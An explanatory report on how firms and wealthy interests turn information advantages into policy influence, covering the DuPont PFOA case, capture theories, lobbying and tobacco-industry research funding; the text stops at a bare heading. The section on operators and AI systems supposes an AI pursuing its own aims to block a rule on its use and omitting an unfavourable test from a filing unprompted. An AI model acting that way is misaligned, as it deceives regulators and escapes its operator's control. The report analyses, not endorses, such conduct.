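# How concentrated wealth turned information advantages into political power, and which of those methods AI could use

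## How governments depend on information from interested parties

Governments write rules for products, factories and markets that they do not run themselves. The companies that must obey these rules hold much of the information needed to write them, and have a stake in the outcome. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied for decades how firms and rich individuals use this position to weaken, delay or shape public decisions. The subject needs studying again because artificial intelligence makes information much cheaper to produce, sort and send.

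The chemical PFOA is a simple case. DuPont had used it since 1951 to make Teflon-related products at a plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia. In May 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), acting under the plant's hazardous waste permit, asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. No health-based limit for the chemical existed, so DuPont had to propose a provisional safe level, and the agency needed the toxicity data to check the proposal. DuPont replied in June but left out blood data from 1981 that showed the chemical passing from pregnant workers to their fetuses. The agency learned of these data only in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer, sent it copies he had obtained in a class action against the company (EPA 2013, archived memorandum of December 2005).

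DuPont argued that the human data merely confirmed similar results from laboratory animals, which it had already submitted. The company settled in 2005 for a penalty of $10.25 million, "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. An official quoted by EPA called it the agency's largest civil administrative penalty ever. At the statutory daily rate, the theoretical maximum for failing to report the 1981 data alone for nearly twenty years was $183.8 million. But the agency's lawyers saw a risk that a judge would count only the last five years, which would have left $16.6 million, or would find that the omission had not "directly disrupted" the agency's work, which would have left $6.1 million. Under the five-year argument, a company that hides information for longer can hope to have a larger share of the offence excused.

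The gap between what DuPont knew and what the agency knew was an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not. Political power here means the ability to change, delay or block what public authorities decide. An information asymmetry can give a company this power because officials cannot act on a risk they have never heard of.

Regulatory capture is a stronger claim. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence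 could disprove, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can base the account of the public interest on statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

By that standard, the public interest in the PFOA case is fairly clear, because the Toxic Substances Control Act requires manufacturers to report substantial risks immediately. The memorandum shows that DuPont left the data out, but not why it did so or what safe level the agency would have accepted had it seen them. The case is therefore good evidence that an information asymmetry hindered a regulator, but rather weak evidence of capture.

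### Why regulators ask the companies they regulate

Agencies do their own research on some questions, and university scientists can measure what a pollutant does to the lungs as well as any company can. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, argue that this general expertise is not enough once an agency has to regulate a particular industrial practice. The agency then needs to know how large the harm is and what causes it, which changes to the product or process are feasible, and what each change would cost or make worse. A road safety agency that considers requiring air bags, for instance, has to know not only how many lives the bags save but also whether the added price will keep people in older, less safe cars and whether the bags will injure children. Manufacturers learn much of this in the ordinary course of business.

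Governments can waste effort trying to reproduce information that an industry already holds. When David Kessler, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, wanted to know whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine, agency chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and found nothing useful. Kessler got much better information from inside the industry.

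Legally compelling companies to provide information helps less than one might expect. An agency can demand only what Congress has authorised it to demand, and it has to know what to ask for. Companies that comply tend to provide only what was demanded, and those that resist can spend years in hearings and appeals. Companies can also choose not to collect information. Coglianese and colleagues point out that ignorance benefits a firm if knowledge would bring pressure to make costly changes.

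Industry information is often the best available, and firms readily share it when it supports their case. But an official who receives only accurate documents can still draw the wrong conclusions if the firm chose which ones to send.

### From wealth to policy and back

Wealth can shape policy through a repeating cycle. The wealthy buy private knowledge, or control over what other people learn, which changes what officials or voters believe or can prove. The resulting policy protects that wealth, which can then be used to influence policy again.

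*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a similar loop, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A firm with a large market share is better able to influence government and has more reason to, because it has more to lose from government decisions. His historical example is the English East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600 and kept some part of it until 1833 by lobbying, bribing and lending £3.2 million to the Treasury.

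The circle in Zingales's account can operate without secret knowledge. The informational version adds a step that can fail, because officials may disbelieve what they hear or a rival may contradict it. The economist Sam Peltzman, writing in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, points out that business resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the health and environmental regulation of the 1970s, but failed to stop any of them. Peltzman thinks the industry's advantage shows mostly afterwards, in how the new agencies do their work. By then the industry knows it has a large stake, while each consumer's stake is too small to be worth studying.

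### Where information enters US decisions

Congress hears from interested parties in public hearings, where invited witnesses testify, and through lobbyists, who mostly talk to members and their staff in private. Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025* takes its total from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains that the law requires lobbying firms to report each quarter who lobbied for each client, on which issues, which agencies or houses of Congress they approached, and how much the client paid. The filings do not record what the lobbyists said.

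Statutes leave many details for agencies to decide. Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that delegating lets Congress focus on the large questions and leave technical detail to specialists. The amount left open varies widely. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013) cites one statute that sets pension insurance premiums to the dollar and another that requires only that the marketing of farm produce be "orderly". Agencies were issuing more than 3,000 final rules a year at that time. A company that cares about such details therefore often has reason to lobby the agency.

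Most of these rules go through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may submit written comments. The agency must consider these comments before it issues a final rule. The White House budget office reviews the more significant rules from most agencies during this process, and Congress or a court can overturn the final rule.

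PFOA is going through this procedure now. In 2024 the EPA limited it in drinking water to 4.0 parts per trillion. DuPont's own guideline for the water of nearby communities had once been 1 part per billion, which is 250 times as high. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026), published in May, proposed to keep the limit but give water systems that ask for it until April 2031 to comply, instead of April 2029. The EPA took comments until July 20. One came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Environmental groups are also interested parties, and they too select which facts to present. NRDC (2026) opposed the delay and reminded the agency that it had known since at least 1998 that such chemicals were building up in Americans' blood.

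Courts enforce the duty to consider comments. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and satisfactorily explain its actions, so an unanswered technical objection can become the basis of a lawsuit. In 1980 the Court had ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must show a "significant risk" before it sets a new health standard. The agency therefore bears the burden of proof, even though the evidence may be in a company's files. An advisory committee found in 2000 that the agency took ten years on average to issue a standard. It is unclear whether the procedures are to blame, and the Congressional Research Service lists missing data, court challenges and delays imposed by Congress as other possible causes. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, count public comment and judicial review among the defences against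 capture. These procedures may well help outsiders expose bad rules, but an affected industry can also use them to contest good ones.

In court, judges and juries decide on the evidence that the parties bring. Before trial, each side can force the other to hand over internal documents, a process called discovery. Private plaintiffs can therefore end up better informed than a federal agency, as happened with the 1981 data. Courts also review agency rules. Three entities have challenged the 2024 drinking water rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s PFAS Drinking Water Regulation*, and water systems do not yet know which parts of it they will have to meet by 2029.

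In the European Union, the European Commission, its executive, drafts nearly all legislation, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt it, so outsiders benefit from reaching Commission staff early. The Commission consults the public, but no general statute specifies how it must respond. For chemicals, the EU has moved the burden of proof to firms. Under its 2006 REACH regulation, a firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with safety data or stay out of the market. Regulators still depend on the firm, which runs or commissions the tests. Courts in most member states offer nothing like American discovery, so a lawyer like Bilott would have had a harder time getting the documents in Europe.

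### Information and money

Influence through information works by changing what someone believes, whereas a bribe or campaign gift can work without changing any beliefs. Peltzman gives an example of how little facts sometimes matter. In 1970 and 1971 he sat on a White House committee that was considering whether to open trucking and railways to more competition. Transport economists had long understood what the existing rules cost. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, killed the plan anyway, because truckers and their union had members in most congressional districts and had frightened his colleagues. As president a few years later, with inflation rising and the railways failing, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and within five years all of it was law.

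US law has barred corporations from giving directly to federal candidates since 1907, and Zingales considers cash bribes relatively rare. Firms can instead hint at future jobs for officials, and the hint is more persuasive when the firm looks likely to survive. Zingales notes that during the 2008 financial crisis, such a hint was persuasive from JPMorgan Chase but much less so from Citigroup. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó 2006), a review of the research, treats informational lobbying, job moves and coercive pressure as separate mechanisms.

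Campaigns to influence government combine money and information for practical reasons. A study or legal memo is useless until someone reads it, and officials are more likely to answer a donor's call. Money also pays for the people who produce the information. In elections, the spending mostly buys messages to voters, so money and information are hard to separate, and if voters cannot find out who paid for a message, that is another information asymmetry.

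The AI industry now does all of this at once. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and individuals such as Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The companies also lobby. The Center is an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on political money, and its total does not show what the donors got for their spending.

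### Operators and AI systems

An operator is the person, company or government that runs and directs an AI system. When a trade association has a model draft its comments on a proposed rule, the association is the operator. It sets the aim, provides the money and bears the legal liability, while AI changes how quickly and cheaply the association can act.

An AI system that pursued its own aims might try to block a rule restricting its use without anyone having asked it to. It would lack some of the means that wealthy people and companies use to influence policy, since it owns no property and cannot sue or testify in its own name. It could still have an information advantage, because it may handle data that no person has read.

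An AI system's own aims can be hard to distinguish from its operator's. Suppose a company tells a system to keep compliance costs down, and the system leaves an unfavourable test out of a filing to do so, without being told to. To find out whether the system also had aims of its own, one would have to see what it does when the omission no longer helps the company.

AI developers are both operators and a regulated industry. An official who wants to limit what a model may do will often have to rely on the developer's own tests, which is roughly the position the EPA was in with DuPont in 1997.

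### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of research on these questions support different conclusions. A formal model shows that a kind of influence is possible if people respond to incentives in a certain way, but not how often they do. Archives, such as the internal papers of tobacco and oil companies, can reveal intent but are weaker evidence of effect. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would come to adopt the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it contains a prediction and no evidence of what the commission did. Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies can detect bias in the research, but they don't show whether any official acted on it. Lobbying and voting records show associations,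 which are easy to over-interpret. The economist Roger Noll warned that because every regulation shifts income, a search for winners is nearly certain to find some. A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, gives stronger evidence of an effect. A randomised experiment can establish cause, but usually on a small scale and over a short time, and often with volunteers in place of officials.

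## Theory: how an information advantage becomes influence

Suppose a rule raises the price of a household product, so that 100 million buyers each pay a dollar more a year and the five firms that make it each gain $20 million. A buyer who spends an evening studying the rule gives up time worth more than the extra dollar, while each firm can profitably spend millions to keep the rule. Peltzman, in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, traces this reasoning to two earlier writers. Anthony Downs called the buyer's choice not to study the rule rational ignorance. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups also struggle to act on what they do know, because each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Five firms have less of this problem, since each receives a fifth of the gains.

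George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of regulation on these two ideas in 1971. He and Claire Friedland had found no evidence that regulating electric utilities lowered prices for consumers, and he wanted to know why such regulation persisted. He argued that an industry generally obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

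Other contributors to the collection think Stigler went too far. The law professor Richard Epstein argues that industry loses far more often than Stigler supposed, mainly on issues so well known that public pressure overwhelms the organised firms. He thinks industry does better with small statutory changes that few people notice. The economist Andrei Shleifer points out that officials also make bad policy out of ideology, ignorance or a narrow sense of their job. He says the European Union got its COVID-19 vaccines cheaply but late because it gave the job of buying them to a procurement agency that saw its goal as getting a low price. A bad rule alone is therefore poor evidence that an industry obtained it.

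Stigler's theory predicts who will bother to become informed, but not how the informed side changes a decision. It may do so mainly through money or votes. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this structural view with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to adopt its views. Economists and political scientists have also built more exact models of how information itself can give a firm influence. These models differ mainly in what they assume the official knows about whoever provides the information.

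### Why silence does not always give a secret away

In theory, hiding bad news is difficult. Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, considered a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them, and showed that buyers will assume that any facts he withholds are unfavourable. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same result.

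Suppose products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each maker knows its score and can prove it at no cost. If every maker stays silent, a regulator can only assume the average, 50, so makers with scores above 50 do better to publish. The products of the makers who are still silent then average 25, which gives makers with scores between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a maker with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

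It depends on the regulator knowing that the maker has a score. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer is that shareholders cannot tell whether the manager has anything to disclose.

Suppose that only half the makers have tested their products, and that an untested maker cannot prove it has no result. The regulator then cannot tell whether a silent maker is hiding a bad score or has no score. In equilibrium, the regulator rates all silent products at about 41, and tested makers with lower scores stay silent. If nine in ten makers have tested, this cut-off falls to about 24, so even a small chance that a maker has no result lets tested makers hide quite a lot of bad scores.

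The EPA was in this position with DuPont. It did not know that the company had collected any blood data, so it could infer nothing from the absence of the 1981 results. In Dye's setting, the regulator's problem gets worse as more firms choose not to test, as Coglianese and colleagues describe, because a firm that did test can then more believably claim to have no data.

Unravelling also requires an audience that can act on a suspicion. An investor who distrusts a silent manager can sell the shares. But the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show a significant risk before it sets a new health standard, and it cannot use a company's silence as evidence of that risk. The EU's REACH regulation is closer to the models of Grossman and Milgrom, because a firm that submits no safety data has to stay out of the market.

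### An agency between the legislature and the firm

In these disclosure models, the firm deals directly with the decision-maker. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) adds an agency between the firm and the legislature. The legislature sets the terms on which the firm operates but cannot see the firm's costs. The agency sometimes finds evidence of those costs and can either report it or hide it.

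Say the legislature wants 100,000 units of something but doesn't know whether the firm's cost is $6 or $10 a unit. To be sure of getting the units, the legislature has to offer $10. If the firm's cost is $6, it keeps $400,000. This is its information rent, the extra profit that a firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its true costs or risks. If the agency reports evidence that the cost is $6, the legislature can pay $6 and the rent disappears. The firm would pay the agency up to $400,000 not to report that evidence.

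Such payments are usually worth less to the official than they cost the firm. If a promise of a later job is worth only half its cost, for example, the official can gain at most $200,000. The legislature could offer a $200,000 reward for evidence of low costs, which is still cheaper than paying the rent. It could also reduce the rent by buying fewer units from a firm that claims high costs. If it buys only 60,000, a low-cost firm that makes this claim gains $240,000, and a reward of $120,000 is enough. But when costs really are high, the public gets 40,000 fewer units.

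Laffont and Tirole conclude that a legislature that fears capture will reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. One way is a contract that lets the firm keep little of what it saves by cutting costs. This protects the agency's honesty but gives the firm less reason to become efficient. They also find that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by how much the industry knows that Congress does not. The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* contrasts this with a supply-and-demand theory, in which the group willing to pay the most wins. In Laffont and Tirole's model, money buys more influence when the industry has a larger information advantage over Congress.

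This account is weak because it relies on secret deals. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) notes that researchers seldom find either the bribes or the recommended rewards in Western countries. Most agencies employ career civil servants with limited discretion, yet many of their rulings favour the firms they regulate. Agrell and Gautier's model explains this without any deal. The agency has to spend money to study the firm's costs, while the firm offers a less accurate study for free. The legislature can see that the agency has delivered a report but cannot judge how good it is, so the agency passes on the firm's study and saves the expense.

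In the earlier example, suppose the legislature buys only 25,000 units at the high price if a report indicates low costs, but 100,000 if it indicates high costs. A low-cost firm can then earn a rent of $100,000 in the first case and $400,000 in the second. If the agency does the study and correctly identifies a low-cost firm 90% of the time, that firm earns $130,000 on average. If the firm does the study and it is right only 60% of the time, the average rises to $220,000. The firm is $90,000 better off and the agency has also gained, so neither has to promise the other anything.

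The firm helps only because the agency could do the work itself; if the agency had no analysts, the firm would do better to send nothing. The better the agency's own study would be, the more accurate the firm's must be for the legislature to accept it instead. Agrell and Gautier therefore think a government should keep expert staff even if those staff rarely produce a study. They also show that a legislature may sensibly tolerate soft capture, because paying the agency enough to insist on its own research can cost more than the better information is worth.

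The examples fit the theory but do not prove it. In 1974 OSHA relied on an estimate by industry consultants that a rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, would cost $1 billion. It actually cost between $228 million and $278 million. The consultants may have exaggerated, or firms may have found cheaper methods once the rule forced them to look. In Sweden, the electricity regulator was supposed to write rules on the quality of service, and in 2001 it endorsed a voluntary scheme that the industry association had drafted. When parliament pressed for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal still drew on the structure and payment amounts of the industry's scheme. The Swedish case is closer to what the model describes, but the regulator may also have borrowed from the scheme because it was good. The model gives the legislature only one source of information, so it cannot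 show how much a study from a rival firm or a consumer group would help.

### Free help for allies

Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them, whereas they would spend most of their time with undecided legislators if lobbying worked mainly by persuasion. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, trace this observation to a 1963 study of American trade policy and argue that the usual theories cannot explain it. The evidence for vote buying is also odd. One careful analysis of farm bills implied that agricultural groups won votes in 1985 by raising their contributions by just $180, an implausibly small amount.

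Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists give legislators free labour and expertise. A legislator has to work to influence a bill, for instance by drafting amendments and building coalitions. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, so they can supply policy analysis, speeches and head counts with little effort from the legislator. This help lets legislators do more on an issue without changing their minds about it.

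Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on air quality. If a lobbyist saves it ten hours by writing a speech it needed anyway, and the office divides its time as before, only two of the saved hours go to air quality. An office that already spends 60 hours on air quality would put six of the ten into it, so lobbyists gain more by helping their strongest allies. Lobbyists can also tie their help to the office's own effort. If a lobbyist adds an hour for each hour that staff spend on air quality, 20 hours of staff time produce 40 hours of work, and the office has a reason to move more staff time to the issue. Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying resembles this second arrangement, which economists call a matching grant.

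They still expect persuasion when a legislator has weak views, a public vote will probably decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. These conditions seldom hold together, because much of the work on a bill takes place in committee or behind the scenes. A study that looks only for changed votes will underestimate the effect of lobbying if lobbyists mostly help their allies work harder or win over colleagues.

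The theory also explains how legislators can produce an unequal result without doing anything corrupt when they accept useful research from groups they already support. Groups that can pay for research and lobbyists get more of their allies' time, and other constituents may get less. Public interest groups can offer this kind of help too, often with a better reputation for accuracy, but businesses employ far more lobbyists.

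Hall and Deardorff leave their eleven hypotheses for later research to test. They also take the legislator's views as given, although an industry may have helped shape those views years earlier. In their theory, the lobbyist has no reason to mislead the legislator because both want the same thing. Hall and Deardorff admit this is less certain when the two share a goal but disagree about the details of a bill, as must often happen.

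Lobbyists can also use this kind of help to influence an agency through Congress. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, apply the subsidy theory to legislators who contest agency decisions. Contesting a decision takes a lot of work and brings the legislator little reward, but lobbyists can make it worthwhile by doing much of the work. The agency may then face a well-briefed legislator and the threat of an investigation.

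### More information than an agency can use

Companies can also gain influence by sending too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that a party can gain control over a regulator through the volume and technical complexity of what it submits, and calls this information capture. Over the life of a rule, an agency may receive letters, calls, memoranda, formal comments, petitions and notices of appeal. It must consider every comment, and US law sets no limit on their number or length. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure". Appeals courts limit the pages, margins and even font size of a brief, so lawyers have to work out which arguments matter.

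With so much information, agency staff have to find the important points among trivial ones, and they know that an objection they fail to answer may lead to a lawsuit. Groups with little money that oppose the industry have to read the same material before they can contest it. As the record grows, taking part costs them more, and the dispute becomes harder to explain to donors. Some drop out, perhaps halfway through. The agency then hears only from the industry and loses critics who could have told it which of the industry's points were weak.

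Olson's theory explains why such groups are hard to organise. Wagner adds that they can organise and still lack the resources to do the reading. Her account also applies to officials who cannot be bribed and want to resist the industry. A company may not intend the effect, because ordinary legal caution is reason enough to put every argument on the record. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would not count such a case as regulatory capture, even if the resulting rule were the same.

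It is hard to say how much information is too much. A long comment on a chemical plant may contain nothing superfluous, because the plant is complicated. Wagner acknowledges that the right amount depends on the audience and leaves the question to experiments with different limits. Without some standard, one cannot tell information capture from thorough participation by the size of the file. It would help to know whether other groups dropped out as the file grew, and whether the rule then moved towards the side that remained.

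### How true findings can mislead

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) examines whether a propagandist could mislead policymakers without hiding or falsifying any research. In its simulation, inspired by the tobacco industry's response to evidence about smoking, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new, and scientists know only that it works either 55% or 45% of the time. The true figure is 55%.

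Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who favour B try it on, say, ten patients, share the result with colleagues and update their beliefs. Those who favour A keep using A and produce no evidence about B. Policymakers start out sceptical of B, run no trials and learn from the scientists they listen to. The propagandist uses selective sharing, which means publicising only the genuine, independent findings that favour one's side. It sees every result and sends all the policymakers the ones in which B worked less than half the time.

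Many such findings arise by chance. If B's true success rate is 55%, about 26% of ten-patient studies will still show fewer than five successes. The observed success rate will be below half in 13% of 100-patient studies and 0.07% of 1,000-patient studies.

If a study has four successes and six failures, Bayes' rule compares the probability of that result if B works 55% of the time with its probability if B works 45% of the time. The ratio is (0.55⁴ × 0.45⁶) / (0.45⁴ × 0.55⁶), which simplifies to (0.45/0.55)², or about 0.67. A policymaker who thought the two rates equally likely moves from odds of 1 to 0.67, or a 40% probability that B is better. One who started at 25% falls to 18%. Each failure multiplies the odds by 9/11, and each success multiplies them by 11/9.

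Whether the propagandist misleads a policymaker depends, on average, on how many scientists the policymaker listens to. A typical ten-patient study of B averages 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one success. Unfavourable studies average three more failures than successes, so each cancels about three typical ones. If 20 scientists test B, about five get an unfavourable result in each round, and the propagandist passes on about 16 surplus failures. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists hears only ten surplus successes, and so drifts towards certainty that B is worse. One who listens to all 20 hears 20 surplus successes and eventually learns the truth, although more slowly than without the propagandist. The simulations by Weatherall and colleagues show the same pattern. In many of them, the policymakers became nearly certain that B was worse while the scientists agreed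 that it was better.

Part of the effect comes from double counting, because a policymaker may hear about the same bad result from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition makes evidence more persuasive. They found similar but weaker results without double counting. By the same arithmetic, a policymaker who counts each study once has to listen to about nine of the 20 scientists to reach the truth, while one who double counts has to listen to about 16.

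Larger studies help a great deal. If each study has 100 patients, a policymaker who listens to just two of the 20 scientists will on average reach the truth, even with double counting. A larger difference between the treatments also helps. If B works 70% of the time, fewer than 5% of ten-patient studies will show it working in less than half of their patients.

Adding more scientists can make a policymaker easier to mislead. Suppose the policymaker has time to listen to only ten. If there are ten in total, their surplus successes outweigh the eight or so surplus failures that the propagandist can find. If there are 20, the policymaker still hears from ten, but the propagandist has twice as many bad results to choose from, and the failures outweigh the successes. A slow scientific debate can also help the propagandist. Earlier simulations by Kevin Zollman had suggested that scientists who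 communicate less and take longer to agree are more likely to reach the right answer. Weatherall and colleagues found that, where misleading results are common, the delay gives the propagandist more time to use them.

### Paying for research

In a second version of the model, the propagandist pays for studies that use the same methods as everyone else's but publishes only the unfavourable ones. This strategy is called biased production. The table shows what 1,000 trials of B would yield on average, depending on how the propagandist divides them into studies.

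| Patients per study | Number of studies | Share below half | Studies to publish | Surplus failures in the published studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007 | less than 0.01 |

The same trials, published in full, would show about 100 more successes than failures. The propagandist therefore does best by running the smallest studies that an audience will take seriously. Independent scientists also run many small studies, because they often have little money and career reasons to publish frequently. These studies give the propagandist more results to share selectively.

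More independent scientists always help the policymakers under biased production, because the propagandist does not use their results. But Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the better strategy for an industry. A company's own studies cost money and may not produce the result it wants. People may also dismiss the studies because the company paid for them.

A company can instead fund researchers whose honest methods already tend to give the result it wants, so no one has to change a method or suppress a result. Holman and Bruner called this industrial selection in 2017. Their main example, which Weatherall and colleagues describe, is a class of heart drugs. Some researchers tested whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they did. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded only the first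 kind of study. The money let scientists who already used the favourable method publish more, run larger studies and train students who would go on to use it too.

The choice of question can serve the same purpose. A company whose product causes lung cancer can benefit from sound research showing that asbestos causes it too. Industrial selection also gives companies more favourable findings to share selectively. It removes a safeguard, because large studies protect policymakers from chance results but not from a method that measures the wrong thing.

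### Balanced reporting

Journalists can have a similar effect without wanting to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round and is the policymakers' only source. Favourable studies of B are on average slightly stronger than unfavourable ones, so the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly. With ten-patient studies, a balanced pair contains on average about half a surplus success, while two studies picked at random contain two. Balanced reporting never left policymakers with more accurate beliefs than random or complete reporting did in any of the settings tested.

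### What the simulations assume about policymakers

The policymakers that Weatherall and colleagues describe as rational are rational only in a narrow sense. They treat the propagandist's studies like any others and don't ask, as Milgrom's buyers would, why all of them point the same way. Suppose a policymaker knows that 20 scientists are each testing B on ten patients and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable result. If B were worse than A, about ten such results should arrive in each round. If only five do, that is good evidence that B is better. To reason like this, the policymaker must know how many studies exist, and real officials often don't. The propagandist relies on the same kind of ignorance that lets Dye's managers stay silent. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could adjust for filtered evidence, but they leave it to later work to establish when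 this would succeed.

The simulations help identify conditions under which selective sharing can mislead people, but they cannot establish that it delayed any actual law. Tobacco regulation might have come slowly anyway, because doctors and legislators widely accepted smoking and the industry gave so much money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues accept this, and base their belief that the strategy mattered on both the historical record and the model. The simulations also cannot show how long a real delay was, because that would depend on assumed values, such as how many scientists an official consults and how sceptical the official was to begin with.

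## Internal company documents: tobacco, oil and sugar

Weatherall and colleagues used the historical record on tobacco alongside their simulations. That record is unusually full because lawsuits forced American cigarette companies to hand over their files. An online library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) now holds about 150 million pages from tobacco and other industries, and historians can learn from them what executives planned, which research they paid for and what their own scientists told them.

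### A research committee for cigarettes

In December 1953 the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had just reported that cigarette tar painted on mice caused tumours, and the press was covering the story widely. The companies hired Hill and Knowlton, a public relations firm, which advised them not to rely on attacking the studies. It proposed a committee that would pay for research and have the word "research" in its name. In January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. In it they denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

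When the US government later sued them for fraud, the companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that these promises were not false when they made them. The science was less settled in 1954 than it later became. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Kessler found that scientists reached a consensus that smoking causes disease only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies began a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny any link, even though they recognised one in their internal documents.

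The committee's later spending is a better test of the promise than its founders' intentions. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, internal papers show that the companies set it up for public relations. Respected members of its scientific board reviewed many of the grants, but from 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions themselves. Between 1972 and 1991 the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which the lawyers helped choose and design.

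Law firms that worked for the industry also paid directly for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of how stress and low-protein diets affect health. These were other possible explanations for smokers' illnesses, so the funding was close to what Holman and Bruner called industrial selection. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, told his chairman that the Council had begun as a public relations effort but had become useful in other ways, such as finding scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislatures.

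In 1988, when second-hand smoke had become the main threat to sales, three of the companies founded a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that outside scientists had reviewed, and 70% of these dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4.0 million to projects that tobacco executives on its board had reviewed, and nearly two-thirds of those dealt with second-hand smoke. Most of the projects the executives reviewed measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than how it affected their health. The companies could then use low measurements to argue that exposure was too slight to matter.

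Six scientists funded by the Center testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. One study cited in such testimony had found that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee investigated the study and found altered and fabricated data.

The best-known description of the overall strategy is a memo of May 1972 by Fred Panzer, who did public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. Kessler quotes it in her opinion, in a passage that SourceWatch's *The RICO Case against Tobacco* reproduces. Panzer told the Institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed what he called a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wanted a new campaign to persuade people that other causes, such as heredity, air pollution, viruses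 or hazards at work, were at least as likely as smoking to explain smokers' illnesses.

Panzer's memo is strong evidence of intent, since he was describing the strategy to the man in charge of it. It is weaker evidence that the strategy worked. Panzer praised it for helping to win important battles in politics and the courts, and historians sometimes quote this as evidence of its success, but he was trying to persuade his employer to adopt a more ambitious campaign and gave no example of a law that the old one had stopped.

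### Research abroad

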